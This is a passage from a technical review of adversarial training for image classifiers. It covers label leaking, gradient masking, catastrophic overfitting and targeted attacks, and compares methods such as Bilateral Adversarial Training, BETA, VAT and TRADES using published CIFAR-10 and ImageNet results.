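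The definition doesn't specify which label-free perturbation to use for comparison, and the choice affects which labels count as leaked. If the comparison uses FGSM on the predicted class, the two perturbed images are identical whenever the clean prediction is right, so labels can leak only on images that the model gets wrong. With a target-class perturbation, a label can also count as leaked just because the targeted attack works better on that image.

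Counting individual examples can reveal label leaking that doesn't show up in overall accuracy. Kurakin and colleagues re-examined the MNIST classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues had trained on FGSM perturbations, and found that it also leaked labels. In the worst case, it leaked 79 labels among 10,000 test digits, at $\varepsilon = 0.3$ on pixels scaled from 0 to 1. Nobody had noticed the effect earlier because the attack caused many more errors than the leak prevented, so the error rate was still higher on adversarial digits than on clean ones.

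### All four sources in one comparison

In an appendix, Kurakin and colleagues compared nine training perturbations, covering all four sources, on Inception v3. They evaluated every network on 50,000 images after 90,000 steps.

| Source | Training perturbation | Clean | $\varepsilon = 2$ | $\varepsilon = 4$ | $\varepsilon = 8$ | $\varepsilon = 16$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | None | 76.8% | 40.7% | 39.0% | 37.9% | 36.7% |
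| True label | FGSM | 74.9% | 79.3% | 82.8% | 85.3% | 83.2% |
| True label | Gradient scaled to $L_2$ length $\varepsilon$ * | 76.8% | 44.0% | 33.2% | 26.4% | 22.5% |
| True label | Gradient scaled to $L_\infty$ size $\varepsilon$ * | 75.6% | 52.2% | 39.7% | 30.9% | 25.0% |
| Chosen wrong class | Step towards a random class | 76.4% | 73.0% | 75.4% | 76.5% | 72.5% |
| Chosen wrong class | Step towards the least likely class | 76.3% | 72.9% | 75.1% | 76.2% | 72.2% |
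| Own prediction | FGSM on the predicted class | 76.4% | 43.2% | 42.0% | 40.9% | 40.0% |
| Own prediction | Step that raises the entropy of the prediction | 76.4% | 62.8% | 61.7% | 59.5% | 54.8% |
| Chance | Random signs, $\pm\varepsilon$ per pixel | 76.5% | 38.8% | 36.6% | 35.0% | 32.7% |
| Chance | Truncated normal noise, standard deviation $0.5\varepsilon$ | 76.6% | 38.3% | 36.0% | 34.4% | 31.8% |

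The test perturbation is FGSM, except in the two rows with an asterisk, where it is a step towards the least likely class. Entropy measures how evenly a prediction spreads its probability, so the entropy step makes the model less certain.

Kurakin and colleagues recommend training with the two target-class steps, because networks trained that way had both high clean accuracy and high accuracy under FGSM. They discount the even higher scores in the FGSM row as a product of label leaking. That row also has the lowest clean accuracy, 1.9 points below normal training.

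Training with either kind of noise left the network slightly worse off than training without any perturbation. At $\varepsilon = 16$ the gap was 4.0 points for random signs and 4.9 points for normal noise. With 50,000 test images the sampling error is under half a point, although that doesn't account for differences between training runs. The size of the perturbation cannot explain why random signs failed, because they change every pixel by exactly as much as FGSM does.

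The rows with an asterisk provide little evidence about true-label training in general, because those networks were trained on much weaker perturbations and then evaluated on a different test. An Inception v3 input has about 268,000 numbers, so a perturbation with an $L_2$ length of 16 is around 500 times shorter than an FGSM perturbation with $\varepsilon = 16$.

The result for the predicted class is the most puzzling, and Kurakin and colleagues do not explain it. Predicted and true labels differ only on misclassified images, so this run used the same kind of perturbation as the ordinary FGSM run on most images. Yet its network scored 40.9% at $\varepsilon = 8$, compared with 85.3% for ordinary FGSM. Part of the gap may arise because reading the true label from the perturbation corrects the network's mistakes, while reading the predicted label only repeats the answer it would have given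 anyway. Training on predicted labels would then do little to teach the network to read the perturbation. But this explains only the absence of leaking, since the target-class steps don't reveal the label either and still raised accuracy by more than 30 points at every budget. Training on predicted labels can also produce robustness in other settings, as the CIFAR-10 results of Altinisik and colleagues show.

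The comparison uses only single-step tests, mostly the true-label FGSM test that Kurakin and colleagues advise against using. When they ran iterated attacks on a network trained with least-likely-class steps, most of its apparent robustness disappeared.

| Iterated attack | Training | Clean | $\varepsilon = 2$ | $\varepsilon = 4$ | $\varepsilon = 8$ | $\varepsilon = 16$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
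| Towards the least likely class | Least-likely-class steps | 77.4% | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| Towards the least likely class | Normal | 78.3% | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Away from the true class | Least-likely-class steps | 77.4% | 30.0% | 25.2% | 23.5% | 23.2% |
| Away from the true class | Normal | 78.3% | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |

The adversarially trained network did slightly worse than the normal one against the true-label attack. The researchers did not publish iterated results for the other training perturbations, so the ranking in the larger table may not hold for stronger attacks. They also trained on iterated perturbations, which did not help, and suggested that much larger models might be necessary.

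### The dispute over the cause

Kurakin and colleagues believe that a one-step method using the true label transforms the image in a simple, predictable way that a network can learn to recognise. In their experiments, label leaking disappeared when the perturbation did not use the true label. It also disappeared with iterated attacks, presumably because their output is more varied. The survey *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) gives a similar interpretation, that single-step perturbations are too simple and a model easily overfits to them.

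Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017), in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, found label leaking in a network that had never trained on true-label perturbations. They trained the 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 with least-likely-class steps, and it scored 92.3% on clean images and 95.2% under FGSM at $\varepsilon = 16$. They concluded that label leaking is a natural result of single-step adversarial training.

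Their FGSM test still used the true label. When they tested the same network with least-likely-class steps, so that neither training nor testing involved the true label, accuracy was about 91%, below the clean figure. The experiment therefore shows that a network can benefit from the label in a test perturbation without having been trained on such perturbations, which is hard to explain as a learned response to FGSM in particular. Kurakin and colleagues may have seen the same effect, since their random-target network was as accurate under FGSM at $\varepsilon = 8$ (76.5%) as on clean images (76.4%).

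To explain the effect, Na and colleagues measured how the input gradient changes along the step. In two smaller adversarially trained networks, the gradient at the perturbed image soon stopped resembling the gradient at the clean image, and the correlation between them became slightly negative for budgets between about 1 and 3. Where the correlation is negative, continuing in the original direction lowers the loss. The loss can therefore rise briefly and then fall over a long step, which fits the 110-layer network's accuracy of 86.0% at $\varepsilon = 2$ and 95.2% at $\varepsilon = 16$. They also found that gradients at FGSM images and at least-likely-class images stay similar, so training on one kind of step affects the response to the other. But the negative correlation was weak, and it was an average over 128 images with widely varying values, so it is unclear whether the loss falls enough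 to raise accuracy above the clean level.

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, put the emphasis on the attack. In single-step adversarial training, the same weights determine both the model's answers and the perturbations it trains on. Training can therefore reach a low loss by making the model robust, or by making the single step a poor guide to the worst case:

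$$L(\theta, x_{\text{adv}}, y) \ll \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y).$$

The second outcome is a form of gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues found it in the Inception v3 that Kurakin and colleagues had adversarially trained on least-likely-class steps. A single step achieved on average 19% of the loss that an iterated attack could reach in a normal Inception v3, but 7% in the adversarially trained network. The adversarially trained network's gradients were larger on average than the normal network's (0.17 against 0.10), but they no longer pointed towards the damaging perturbations.

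They also tried the perturbations on other networks. Single-step perturbations computed on the normal Inception v3 caused an error rate of 39.2% on an undefended Inception v4, compared with 31.1% for those computed on the adversarially trained network. Inception v4 had no adversarial training and cannot have learned to resist the attack, so the perturbations themselves had become weaker.

Weak perturbations can explain why a network does almost as well under attack as on clean images, but not why it does better. A harmless perturbation would have left the FGSM-trained Inception v3 at its clean accuracy of 76.6%, so the 12 points above that must come from label information in the perturbation. Masking and leaking are therefore compatible, and the explanation by Na and colleagues also requires the curved loss surface that Tramèr and colleagues describe.

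### Later evidence that networks read their own attacks

Later researchers studied label information in connection with catastrophic overfitting, the sudden loss of robustness to PGD during single-step training. In *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2023) separated the effect of the label in the perturbation from that of the image. They gave each CIFAR-10 image a random label, computed an FGSM step from that label, and counted how often the network predicted the same label for the perturbed image. A working classifier's predictions match random labels about 10% of the time, and a successful attack should lower that rate. In a network that had collapsed during training at $\varepsilon = 16/255$, the rate exceeded 90%, and at 8/255 it reached about 40%, so the perturbation was overriding the image even when its label was wrong.

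They call this self-fitting, because the network learns to recognise information that its own gradients put into the image. In one collapsed network, they traced it to one of the 64 channels in the first layer. That network scored 75.9% on clean images, 99.3% under FGSM and 0.1% under PGD. Removing the channel cut accuracy under FGSM to 13.0% but changed clean accuracy by only 0.4 points. Removing the corresponding channel from a network that had not collapsed lowered its accuracy under FGSM by 2.6 points. In a larger network the separation was less clear, as accuracy fell by 92.4 points under FGSM but also by 10.4 points on clean images.

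The random-label test alone cannot show whether a network recognises a pattern or the step overshoots, as Na and colleagues propose, because an overshooting step would also lower the loss on whichever label produced it. The removed channel is better evidence for recognition. *Mitigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training via Label Information Elimination*, presented at the computer vision conference ICCV in 2025, provides similarly useful evidence. It reports that after a collapse, label information from certain images also makes the network much more likely to predict the intended label on other images. Overshooting depends on the loss surface around one image, so there is no obvious reason for it to carry over.

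*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the pattern to a backdoor trigger, a mark that an attacker plants in training data so that a model later responds to it. The researchers kept a running average of the FGSM sign patterns for each class and added a training term that pushes perturbations away from their class average. At $\varepsilon = 16/255$ on CIFAR-10, a network trained without the term ended with 76.62% accuracy under FGSM and 0% under PGD, while one trained with it ended with 44.15% and 33.99%. This is consistent with perturbations sharing a pattern within each class, but several regularisers that do not target such patterns also prevent the collapse in PGD accuracy.

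Their measurements complicate the explanation by Kurakin and colleagues, who supposed that iterated attacks don't leak because they produce more varied output. Within a class, PGD perturbations were more alike than FGSM perturbations, although the network's predictions on the perturbed images were more uniform with FGSM. Variety in the perturbations therefore doesn't seem to be what prevents leaking with PGD. PGD may avoid it by recomputing the gradient after each step. If a step starts to help the network recognise the correct class, the next gradient points away from that class, whereas FGSM computes the gradient only once.

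Label information may also be in the images before any attack. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues added class patterns to their images and trained a network on them with FGSM. The network collapsed at perturbation budgets that caused no collapse with the original images, and afterwards it relied only on the added patterns. In their view, a network collapses because it finds an easy shortcut and so doesn't learn robust features that are harder to learn.

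The evidence that collapsed networks used label information in their own perturbations is strong, but it comes mostly from small networks on CIFAR-10, and He and colleagues chose training settings that reliably reproduce the collapse. It is less certain that the 2016 ImageNet network worked the same way, although it had the same telltale advantage under FGSM.

### Consequences for testing robustness

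Kurakin and colleagues recommend using the predicted class in single-step tests. This keeps the correct answer out of the test image, but a single step is still a weak test. Their network trained on least-likely-class steps showed no leaking under its own test but still failed against iterated attacks. The network that Na and colleagues trained scored 95.2% under FGSM at $\varepsilon = 16$ but 9.2% under an iterated attack at $\varepsilon = 4$.

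For an iterated attack such as PGD, the true label is the natural choice and causes no known leak, but the steps have to be small compared with the budget. He et al. found that multi-step training with a budget of $\varepsilon = 16/255$ could also collapse when each step was 12/255 or larger, and that adding more steps did not prevent it.

Accuracy above the clean level is a clear warning that the attack is defective, but an attack can be defective without this sign, as happened with the MNIST classifier. Papers differ in what they call label leaking. *Gray-box Adversarial Training* (Vivek, Mopuri and Babu, 2018) uses the term when a model is more accurate on large perturbations than on small ones. By that definition, even the ImageNet network labelled as free of leaking leaks slightly, since its accuracy rose from 72.8% at $\varepsilon = 2$ to 73.4% at $\varepsilon = 8$.

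Perturbations computed on another model offer a further check, because the model under test has no influence on them. Tramèr and colleagues found that the adversarially trained Inception v3 misclassified 26.6% of images perturbed with its own gradients, but 36.3% of those perturbed with the gradients of an undefended Inception v4. Attackers who know a network's weights normally do better than those who don't, so the reversal points to gradient masking. Vivek and colleagues obtained a similar result with versions of the same network saved earlier in training. The finished network resisted its own FGSM perturbations but did poorly against those from its early versions. Vivek and colleagues therefore propose reporting the lowest accuracy across all saved versions.

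## Perturbations aimed at a chosen wrong class

Kurakin and colleagues recommended steps towards a wrong class for single-step training because such steps need not reveal the correct class. Each image has nine wrong classes in CIFAR-10 and 999 in ImageNet, so whoever trains the model has to choose which one to target. This choice affects how strong the training examples are and whether a model that resists them also resists other errors.

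### Choosing the target

Most researchers target the wrong class with the lowest probability (the least likely class), a random wrong class, or the wrong class with the highest probability (the most confusing class). Finding the most confusing class requires the true label, because the most probable class overall is the correct one when the model classifies the image correctly. When the model misclassifies the image, the most confusing class is the model's prediction, and the step pushes the image further toward that wrong class.

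A step that increases the loss on the true label mainly raises the scores of wrong classes that are already fairly probable. A step towards the most confusing class should therefore be about as strong, and a step towards the least likely class should be much weaker.

Wang and Zhang (2018), in *Bilateral Adversarial Training*, tested three adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks against single-step attacks with a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale. The network trained with true-label steps had an accuracy of 55.8% under FGSM, 55.4% under a step towards the most confusing class and 75.5% under a step towards the least likely class. Across the three networks, accuracy was 17.5 to 24.1 points higher under the least-likely step than under FGSM. Their explanation is that a slight change can rarely turn an image into a visually very different class. Vivek and colleagues also found FGSM stronger than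 least-likely or random-target steps on CIFAR-100, for a normally trained network and for networks trained on each of the three attacks.

Random targets add variety because a new target class is drawn each time an image comes up in training, while the least likely class changes only when the model's ranking of the classes does. But on ImageNet a random class usually has little in common with the image, so most of the added variety comes from targets the model was unlikely to confuse with the correct class.

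### Why one target gives only a lower bound

Let $M_t(\delta) = z_t(x+\delta) - z_y(x+\delta)$ be the amount by which the logit of wrong class $t$ exceeds that of the correct class after a perturbation $\delta$. The margin loss is the largest of these values over all the wrong classes. Ties aside, the model misclassifies the image exactly when the margin loss is positive. For any single target $s$,

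$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\, \max_{t \ne y} M_t(\delta) \;=\; \max_{t \ne y}\, \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} M_t(\delta) \;\ge\; \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} M_s(\delta).$$

The equality holds because both sides are the largest value of $M_t(\delta)$ over all pairs of a wrong class and an allowed perturbation, and the order of the search doesn't affect that value. Fixing the target at $s$ leaves fewer pairs to search, so the maximum can only stay the same or fall. The argument holds for any network and any norm, provided that each search finds its true maximum.

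In the three-class example with class 1 correct, $M_2$ is −0.5 and $M_3$ is −2.5 on the clean input. With an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.3, the best perturbation raises $M_2$ to 0.1, so the model misclassifies the input. The best perturbation towards class 3 raises $M_3$ only to −1.6, so a test that aimed only at class 3 would miss the error.

The most confusing class is a good guess for the best target, but it is not always the best. In a linear model, the $L_\infty$ budget needed to raise the score of class $t$ to that of the true class $y$ is the gap between their scores divided by $\|w_t - w_y\|_1$, where $w_t$ is the weight vector of class $t$. A class with a score gap of 0.5 and a norm of 2 requires a budget of 0.25. A class with a gap of 0.6 and a norm of 3 requires only 0.2, although its probability is lower.

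### Whether targeted attacks are weaker or stronger

Lindqvist (2021), in *Target Training Does Adversarial Training Without Adversarial Samples*, reports that Carlini and Wagner consider targeted attacks stronger than untargeted ones, while a 2018 paper by Kurakin and others found them much weaker. Her own experiments support the 2018 finding.

Much of the disagreement comes from comparing different kinds of attack. Making a model output a particular class is harder than making it err, because the chosen class has to score higher than every other class, including the correct one. At the same budget, an exact search for one target therefore cannot succeed on more images than an exact untargeted search. Lindqvist drew her targets at random, so we should expect a weaker result. The gap is even larger in what she calls the worst case, where the attacker tries every target and keeps the hardest.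 In the best case, the attacker keeps the easiest target, and the targeted and untargeted searches succeed on the same number of images.

Because real searches are inexact, trying each target separately can find errors that an untargeted search misses. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, explain why with a linear classifier that has one input and three classes. Moving the input one way lets class 2 overtake the correct class, while moving it the other way raises class 1's logit, but never far enough within the budget. The margin loss is therefore V-shaped, and gradient ascent climbs whichever side it starts on. From a random start, it ends at a point that is still classified correctly half the time, so at least one of two restarts succeeds 75% of the time. A search that uses one restart to target each wrong class always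 succeeds, because each logit difference is linear and has no false peak.

They repeated this experiment with a million random linear classifiers. With three classes and two restarts, ordinary PGD found an error on 96.16% of the vulnerable inputs, and on 92.39% of those where a perturbation could reach only one wrong class. They prove that one run per wrong class is enough if the model is linear over the whole budget and the set of allowed inputs is convex. Deep networks don't meet this condition exactly, but adversarially trained ones tend to be close to linear near the data.

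MultiTargeted, the attack by Gowal and colleagues, runs PGD on each logit difference in turn. With equal computation, it reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network to 44.05%, compared with 44.51% for ordinary PGD. On the MNIST network, ordinary PGD did slightly better, reducing accuracy to 88.21%, compared with 88.43% for MultiTargeted. Gowal and colleagues found that the MNIST network is much less linear near its data, which makes extra random restarts more useful than extra targets.

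Croce and Hein (2020) found the same pattern on a larger scale in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, which introduced AutoAttack. They compared untargeted APGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with the targeted version used in AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted version gave lower accuracy in 35 of 36 comparisons, sometimes by more than 10 points, while on MNIST the untargeted version usually did better. The targeted version ran nine times, once for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes, and the untargeted version only five times, so the extra computation may explain part of the difference.

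Searching over many targets is thus a much stronger test of whether a model can fail at all than trying a single target. But some errors do more harm than others. Reading a stop sign as a speed limit sign is worse than most other mistakes about it, so a defender who fears one particular failure has good reason to train against that target. Some developers do this when they perturb the internal activations of language models.

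### Bilateral Adversarial Training

Wang and Zhang wanted to match the robustness of PGD training with only the computation of a single step. They trained six networks on CIFAR-10, using each of three perturbations with and without a random start. The test attacks in the table have a budget of 8 and start from the clean image.

| Training step | Random start | Clean | FGSM | 7-step PGD | FGSM from an undefended network |
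|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True label | No | 55.2% | 99.1% | 0.0% | 56.2% |
| Least likely class | No | 92.6% | 97.9% | 0.0% | 80.9% |
| Most confusing class | No | 86.4% | 70.7% | 37.6% | 84.3% |
| True label | Yes | 89.8% | 55.8% | 46.4% | 88.0% |
| Least likely class | Yes | 91.4% | 46.6% | 34.1% | 88.2% |
| Most confusing class | Yes | 89.9% | 62.6% | 46.8% | 87.1% |

Without a random start, only the network trained on perturbations aimed at the most confusing class kept any accuracy under PGD. The network trained on perturbations aimed at the least likely class was more accurate under FGSM than on clean images, but had zero accuracy under PGD. Generating the training perturbations without the true label therefore did not prevent the failure.

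With a random start, targeting the most confusing class beats using the true label by 6.8 points under FGSM, but by only 0.4 points under 7-step PGD and 0.5 points under 20-step PGD (43.4% against 42.9%). The two PGD differences are so small that they could easily come from chance variation between training runs. Targeting the least likely class remains clearly worse, at 12.3 points below the true label under 7-step PGD, which is consistent with its weakness as an attack.

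The method gets its name from perturbing the label as well as the image. It moves some of the training label's weight from the correct class to the wrong classes, giving more to those to which the model assigns lower probability and almost none to the most confusing one. Label smoothing, a common regulariser, is the special case in which every wrong class gets an equal share. Perturbed labels raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 43.4% to 55.3%, and label smoothing raised it to 53.3%. Wang and Zhang's reproduction of standard PGD training scored 47.6%, so most of the method's apparent advantage came from the labels.

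The best results came from networks trained with a budget of 4 and tested at 8. They averaged 66.9% accuracy under 20-step PGD, and the best still had 61.4% after 1,000 steps. Oddly, training on smaller perturbations seemed to give more protection against larger ones, but later attacks showed that most of the protection was not real. Croce and Hein tested a network of this kind and measured 26.93% under AutoAttack, compared with 44.04% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. A second network from the same project fell from a reported 58.6% to 29.35%.

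Untargeted APGD on the cross-entropy loss left the first network with 69.62% accuracy. Replacing cross-entropy with a rescaled margin loss, which doesn't change when all the logits are multiplied by a constant, reduced this to 36.58%. Aiming that loss at nine targets in turn reduced it to 29.73%, and the full ensemble lowered it by a few more points. The choice of loss function made much more difference than the choice between targeted and untargeted search. More steps would not have helped PGD much, because the gradient it used was misleading.

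*Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) offers an explanation. The gradient of the margin loss has one part that raises the strongest wrong logit and another that lowers the correct one. If the second part is much larger, it can lead the attack away from perturbations that would cause an error. On the Bilateral Adversarial Training network, PGD succeeded more often when it ignored the correct logit and only raised the strongest wrong one. On a network with standard adversarial training, the full margin loss worked better. Ma and colleagues name label smoothing as a major cause of the imbalance, so the perturbed labels are the most likely cause here. Both networks that Croce and Hein tested had perturbed labels, so their result doesn't show how well training on the most confusing class works by itself.

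### Training against random targets on ImageNet

The first projects to apply multi-step adversarial training to ImageNet used random target classes. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow's *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) added a penalty that pulls the logits of a clean image and its perturbed version together. Xie and colleagues' *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018) used 30 PGD steps per image and added network blocks that smooth out noise in the internal features. According to Wang and Zhang, the first project used 53 GPUs and the second used 128. Wang and Zhang trained their own networks on eight GPUs, using perturbed labels and taking two steps towards the most confusing class.

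Their comparison uses a budget of 16 on the 0–255 scale. The number of attack steps is in brackets.

| Network | Training target | Clean | Random target (10) | Random target (100) | Untargeted (10) | Untargeted (100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, Xie and colleagues | Random | 62.3% | 52.5% | 41.7% | 17.1% | 7.3% |
| ResNet-152, Wang and Zhang | Most confusing | 63.9% | 46.5% | 26.6% | 19.8% | 7.4% |
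| Inception v3, logit pairing | Random | 72.0% | 27.9% | – | – | – |

Only a small part of the robustness to random targets carried over to untargeted attacks. Under 100-step attacks, the network of Xie and colleagues classified 41.7% of images correctly when the attacker aimed at a random class, but 7.3% when any wrong class would do. It led Wang and Zhang's network by 15.1 points against random targets, but not against untargeted attacks, where their network scored 7.4%. Wang and Zhang suggest that the lead came from training and testing on the same kind of attack, and from using much more computation. Their network's 7.4% may be too high, since perturbed labels misdirected this kind of attack on CIFAR-10.

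The number of classes makes the size of the drop less surprising. Suppose an attacker could push an image into any of ten wrong classes but not into the other 989. A random target would be one of the ten only about 1% of the time. The image would therefore nearly always count as robust, unless the search happened to cause some other error along the way, even though an untargeted attacker could succeed every time.

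Random targets can also change which of two networks looks better. Gowal and colleagues tested two ResNet-152 networks from Xie and colleagues, one with denoising blocks and one without. The denoising network appeared more robust under ordinary untargeted PGD, but the two were about equally robust under MultiTargeted. Gowal and colleagues suggest that denoising left fewer wrong classes within reach of each image, so a single untargeted search is more likely to miss those that remain. They add that this doesn't contradict Xie and colleagues, who measured robustness to random targets.

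Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye re-evaluated logit pairing in 2018 and found that a network trained with this defence had only 0.6% accuracy under the threat model for which it was proposed. The original attack had been too weak, so the result is little evidence of how far targeted robustness transfers.

### Giving the attacker and the defender different objectives

The standard min-max objective uses the same loss, usually cross-entropy, to train the model and to find perturbations. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that this is a mistake. Minimising cross-entropy makes sense because it gives an upper bound on the classification error. If the model misclassifies an example, the correct class has a probability of at most one half, so the loss is at least $\log 2$, and a low average loss therefore guarantees few errors. But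 maximising an upper bound doesn't guarantee an error, because the loss can rise a long way without causing one.

In one of their examples, adapted to ten classes, one perturbation leaves the correct class with a probability of 0.11 and every other class at 0.10 or less, so the answer is still correct even though the cross-entropy loss is 2.21. Another perturbation gives the correct class 0.49 and one wrong class 0.51, so the answer is wrong even though the loss is only 0.71. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy picks the first perturbation and misses the one that causes an error.

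Their alternative gives the attacker the margin and leaves the defender with cross-entropy:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[ L(\theta, x + \delta^*, y) \right], \qquad \delta^* \in \arg\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \; \max_{t \ne y} M_t(\delta).$$

The game is no longer zero-sum, because the attacker's gain is not the defender's loss. If any perturbation within the budget causes an error, the exact $\delta^*$ does too, so the defender's loss still bounds the worst-case error, up to a factor of $\log 2$. This bound is no longer guaranteed when the search for $\delta^*$ is inexact, as it is for any large network.

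In practice, the algorithm runs a separate gradient search for each wrong class, keeps the perturbation with the largest margin violation, and updates the weights to lower the cross-entropy on the input with that perturbation. Robey and colleagues call the attack BETA, for "best targeted attack". They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested each at its best checkpoint and at the end of training. Each cell in the table gives the result for the best checkpoint, then the last.

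| Training method | Search steps per class or image | Clean | 40-step PGD | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 10 | 83.7% / 83.2% | 45.9% / 39.5% | 44.4% / 42.6% |
| TRADES | 10 | 81.6% / 81.4% | 47.8% / 42.9% | 43.3% / 41.3% |
| MART | 10 | 78.8% / 77.2% | 48.4% / 41.6% | 45.0% / 42.9% |
| BETA | 10 | 85.4% / 85.3% | 45.2% / 45.0% | 44.3% / 44.1% |
| BETA | 20 | 82.1% / 81.7% | 49.2% / 48.7% | 45.3% / 45.3% |

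At the best checkpoint, 10-step BETA training was about as robust as PGD training and had slightly higher clean accuracy. The two methods differed more later in training, because PGD training led to robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images peaks soon after the first cut in the learning rate and then declines. Between the two checkpoints, robust accuracy under 40-step PGD fell by 6.5 points for the PGD-trained network and by 0.2 points for the 10-step BETA network.

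Robey and colleagues conclude that robust overfitting results from giving the attacker the wrong loss. That claim is strong for evidence from one architecture and one dataset, and the size of the effect depends on the attack used to measure it. Under APGD, the PGD-trained network lost only 1.7 points. Its final accuracy was also higher under APGD than under 40-step PGD, although a stronger attack should lower accuracy.

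BETA training also takes a lot of computation. Ten steps towards each of nine classes make 90 gradient steps per image, compared with 10 for PGD training, and on ImageNet the same procedure would need 9,990. The 20-step version, which had the best robust accuracy, uses 180. Without a PGD baseline given the same computation, it is hard to tell how much of BETA's advantage comes from the new objective. A chapter of Robey's doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), covers the same formulation and experiments.

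When used to test finished networks, BETA with 30 steps per class came within 0.03 to 0.17 points of AutoAttack, which uses more steps, on nine of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks on RobustBench. Targeted APGD with the same number of steps matched or slightly beat BETA on all nine, so most of BETA's strength as an attack probably comes from trying every wrong class.

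## Perturbations computed from the model's own prediction

Virtual adversarial training (VAT) computes perturbations using only the probabilities that the model currently predicts. It can therefore use unlabelled images, unlike BETA and the other margin searches, which need the correct class of every training image. Miyato and colleagues designed VAT to lower the error on ordinary data. Later methods combined the same idea with PGD to make networks robust.

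### The VAT algorithm

One training step goes as follows:

1. Compute the predicted probabilities $p(x)$ for each clean image and hold them fixed.
2. Draw a random vector from a Gaussian distribution for each image and scale it to length 1. Call it $d$.
3. Move the image by $\xi d$, where $\xi = 10^{-6}$, and compute the gradient $g$ of the KL divergence between $p(x)$ and the prediction at the moved image.
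4. Rescale the gradient to the length of the budget, $r = \varepsilon g / \|g\|_2$.
5. Compute the KL divergence between $p(x)$ and $p(x + r)$, average it over the batch, and add it with weight $\alpha$ to the cross-entropy loss on the labelled images.
6. Update the weights to lower this sum, treating $r$ as a constant.

Step 4 of the paper's algorithm box omits $\varepsilon$, but the equation in the text includes it. The procedure takes at most three times as much computation as ordinary training.

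The search cannot start at the clean image, because the gradient of the divergence is zero there. Very close to the clean image, the gradient is approximately $\xi H d$, where $H$ is the Hessian of the divergence. Step 3 therefore multiplies the random vector $d$ by $H$ without computing $H$, which has more than nine million entries for a CIFAR-10 image. The multiplication stretches $d$ most along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, the axis along which the prediction changes fastest. Repeating steps 3 and 4 turns the vector further towards that axis, unless it started exactly perpendicular to it, which is practically impossible with a random start.

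In the three-class example, suppose the random vector is $(1, 0)$, which is 41 degrees from the axis. One iteration turns it to $(0.94, -0.33)$, 22 degrees away, and a second would bring it within about 10 degrees. To second order, a perturbation along the starting vector produces 77% of the largest possible divergence, and one iteration raises that to 92%. Starting from $(-1, 0)$ would have given the opposite perturbation, so for small budgets the direction VAT trains on along the axis depends on the random start.

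More iterations didn't help in the tests by Miyato and colleagues. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labelled images, the test error was 14.18% with one iteration, 14.19% with two and 14.25% with four. They conclude that the largest eigenvalue must have been much larger than the second, and warn that other datasets and models might need more iterations. One iteration also works better because $H$ has at most $k - 1$ nonzero eigenvalues when there are $k$ classes. On CIFAR-10, a single multiplication therefore removes every part of the random vector outside a space of at most nine dimensions, out of 3,072. With two classes, one iteration finds the axis almost exactly.

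### VAT against true-label training on MNIST

Miyato and colleagues compared VAT with true-label adversarial training on MNIST, using a fully connected network and all 60,000 labelled digits. They tuned each method separately on held-out digits. The test error was 1.11% without perturbations, 0.84% with random perturbations, 0.79% with true-label perturbations under an $L_\infty$ budget and 0.71% under an $L_2$ budget, and 0.64% with VAT.

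VAT uses an $L_2$ budget, so the closest comparison is with the true-label method's 0.71%. The difference is seven digits in 10,000, and the standard deviations over repeated runs were 0.05 percentage points for VAT and 0.03 for the true-label method. The result is good evidence that a perturbation can regularise a network without using the label, but weaker evidence that leaving out the label is an advantage.

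These error rates are for unaltered digits, so they don't measure robustness to PGD. Miyato and colleagues also tested a VAT-trained CIFAR-10 network on perturbed images, where it made far fewer errors than a normally trained one, but they generated the perturbations with VAT's own search. The budget that gave the best accuracy on CIFAR-10 also made the perturbed images close to unrecognisable, whereas a security test normally uses changes that a person would hardly notice.

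### TRADES

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, introduced TRADES, which uses the label for accuracy and the model's prediction for robustness. They start by splitting the robust error into the sum of two rates. The natural error is the rate at which the model misclassifies clean images. The boundary error is the rate at which it classifies the clean image correctly but some perturbation within the budget changes the prediction.

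Accuracy on clean inputs can conflict with robustness. In one of the paper's examples, the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct class alternates from one interval of length $\varepsilon$ to the next. A classifier that follows the alternation makes no errors on clean inputs, but its robust error is 100% because an attacker can always push an input into a neighbouring interval. A classifier that gives the same answer everywhere is wrong half the time, with or without an attack.

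TRADES has one loss term for each kind of error:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[ L(\theta, x, y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} D[p(x), p(x + \delta)] \right].$$

The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy on the clean image. The second does not use the label and penalises the largest change in the prediction that the search finds. The weight $\beta$, which Zhang and colleagues write as $1/\lambda$, sets the balance between the two terms. Papers differ on the order of the two predictions in the divergence. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) note in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* that the published code uses the clean prediction as the reference.

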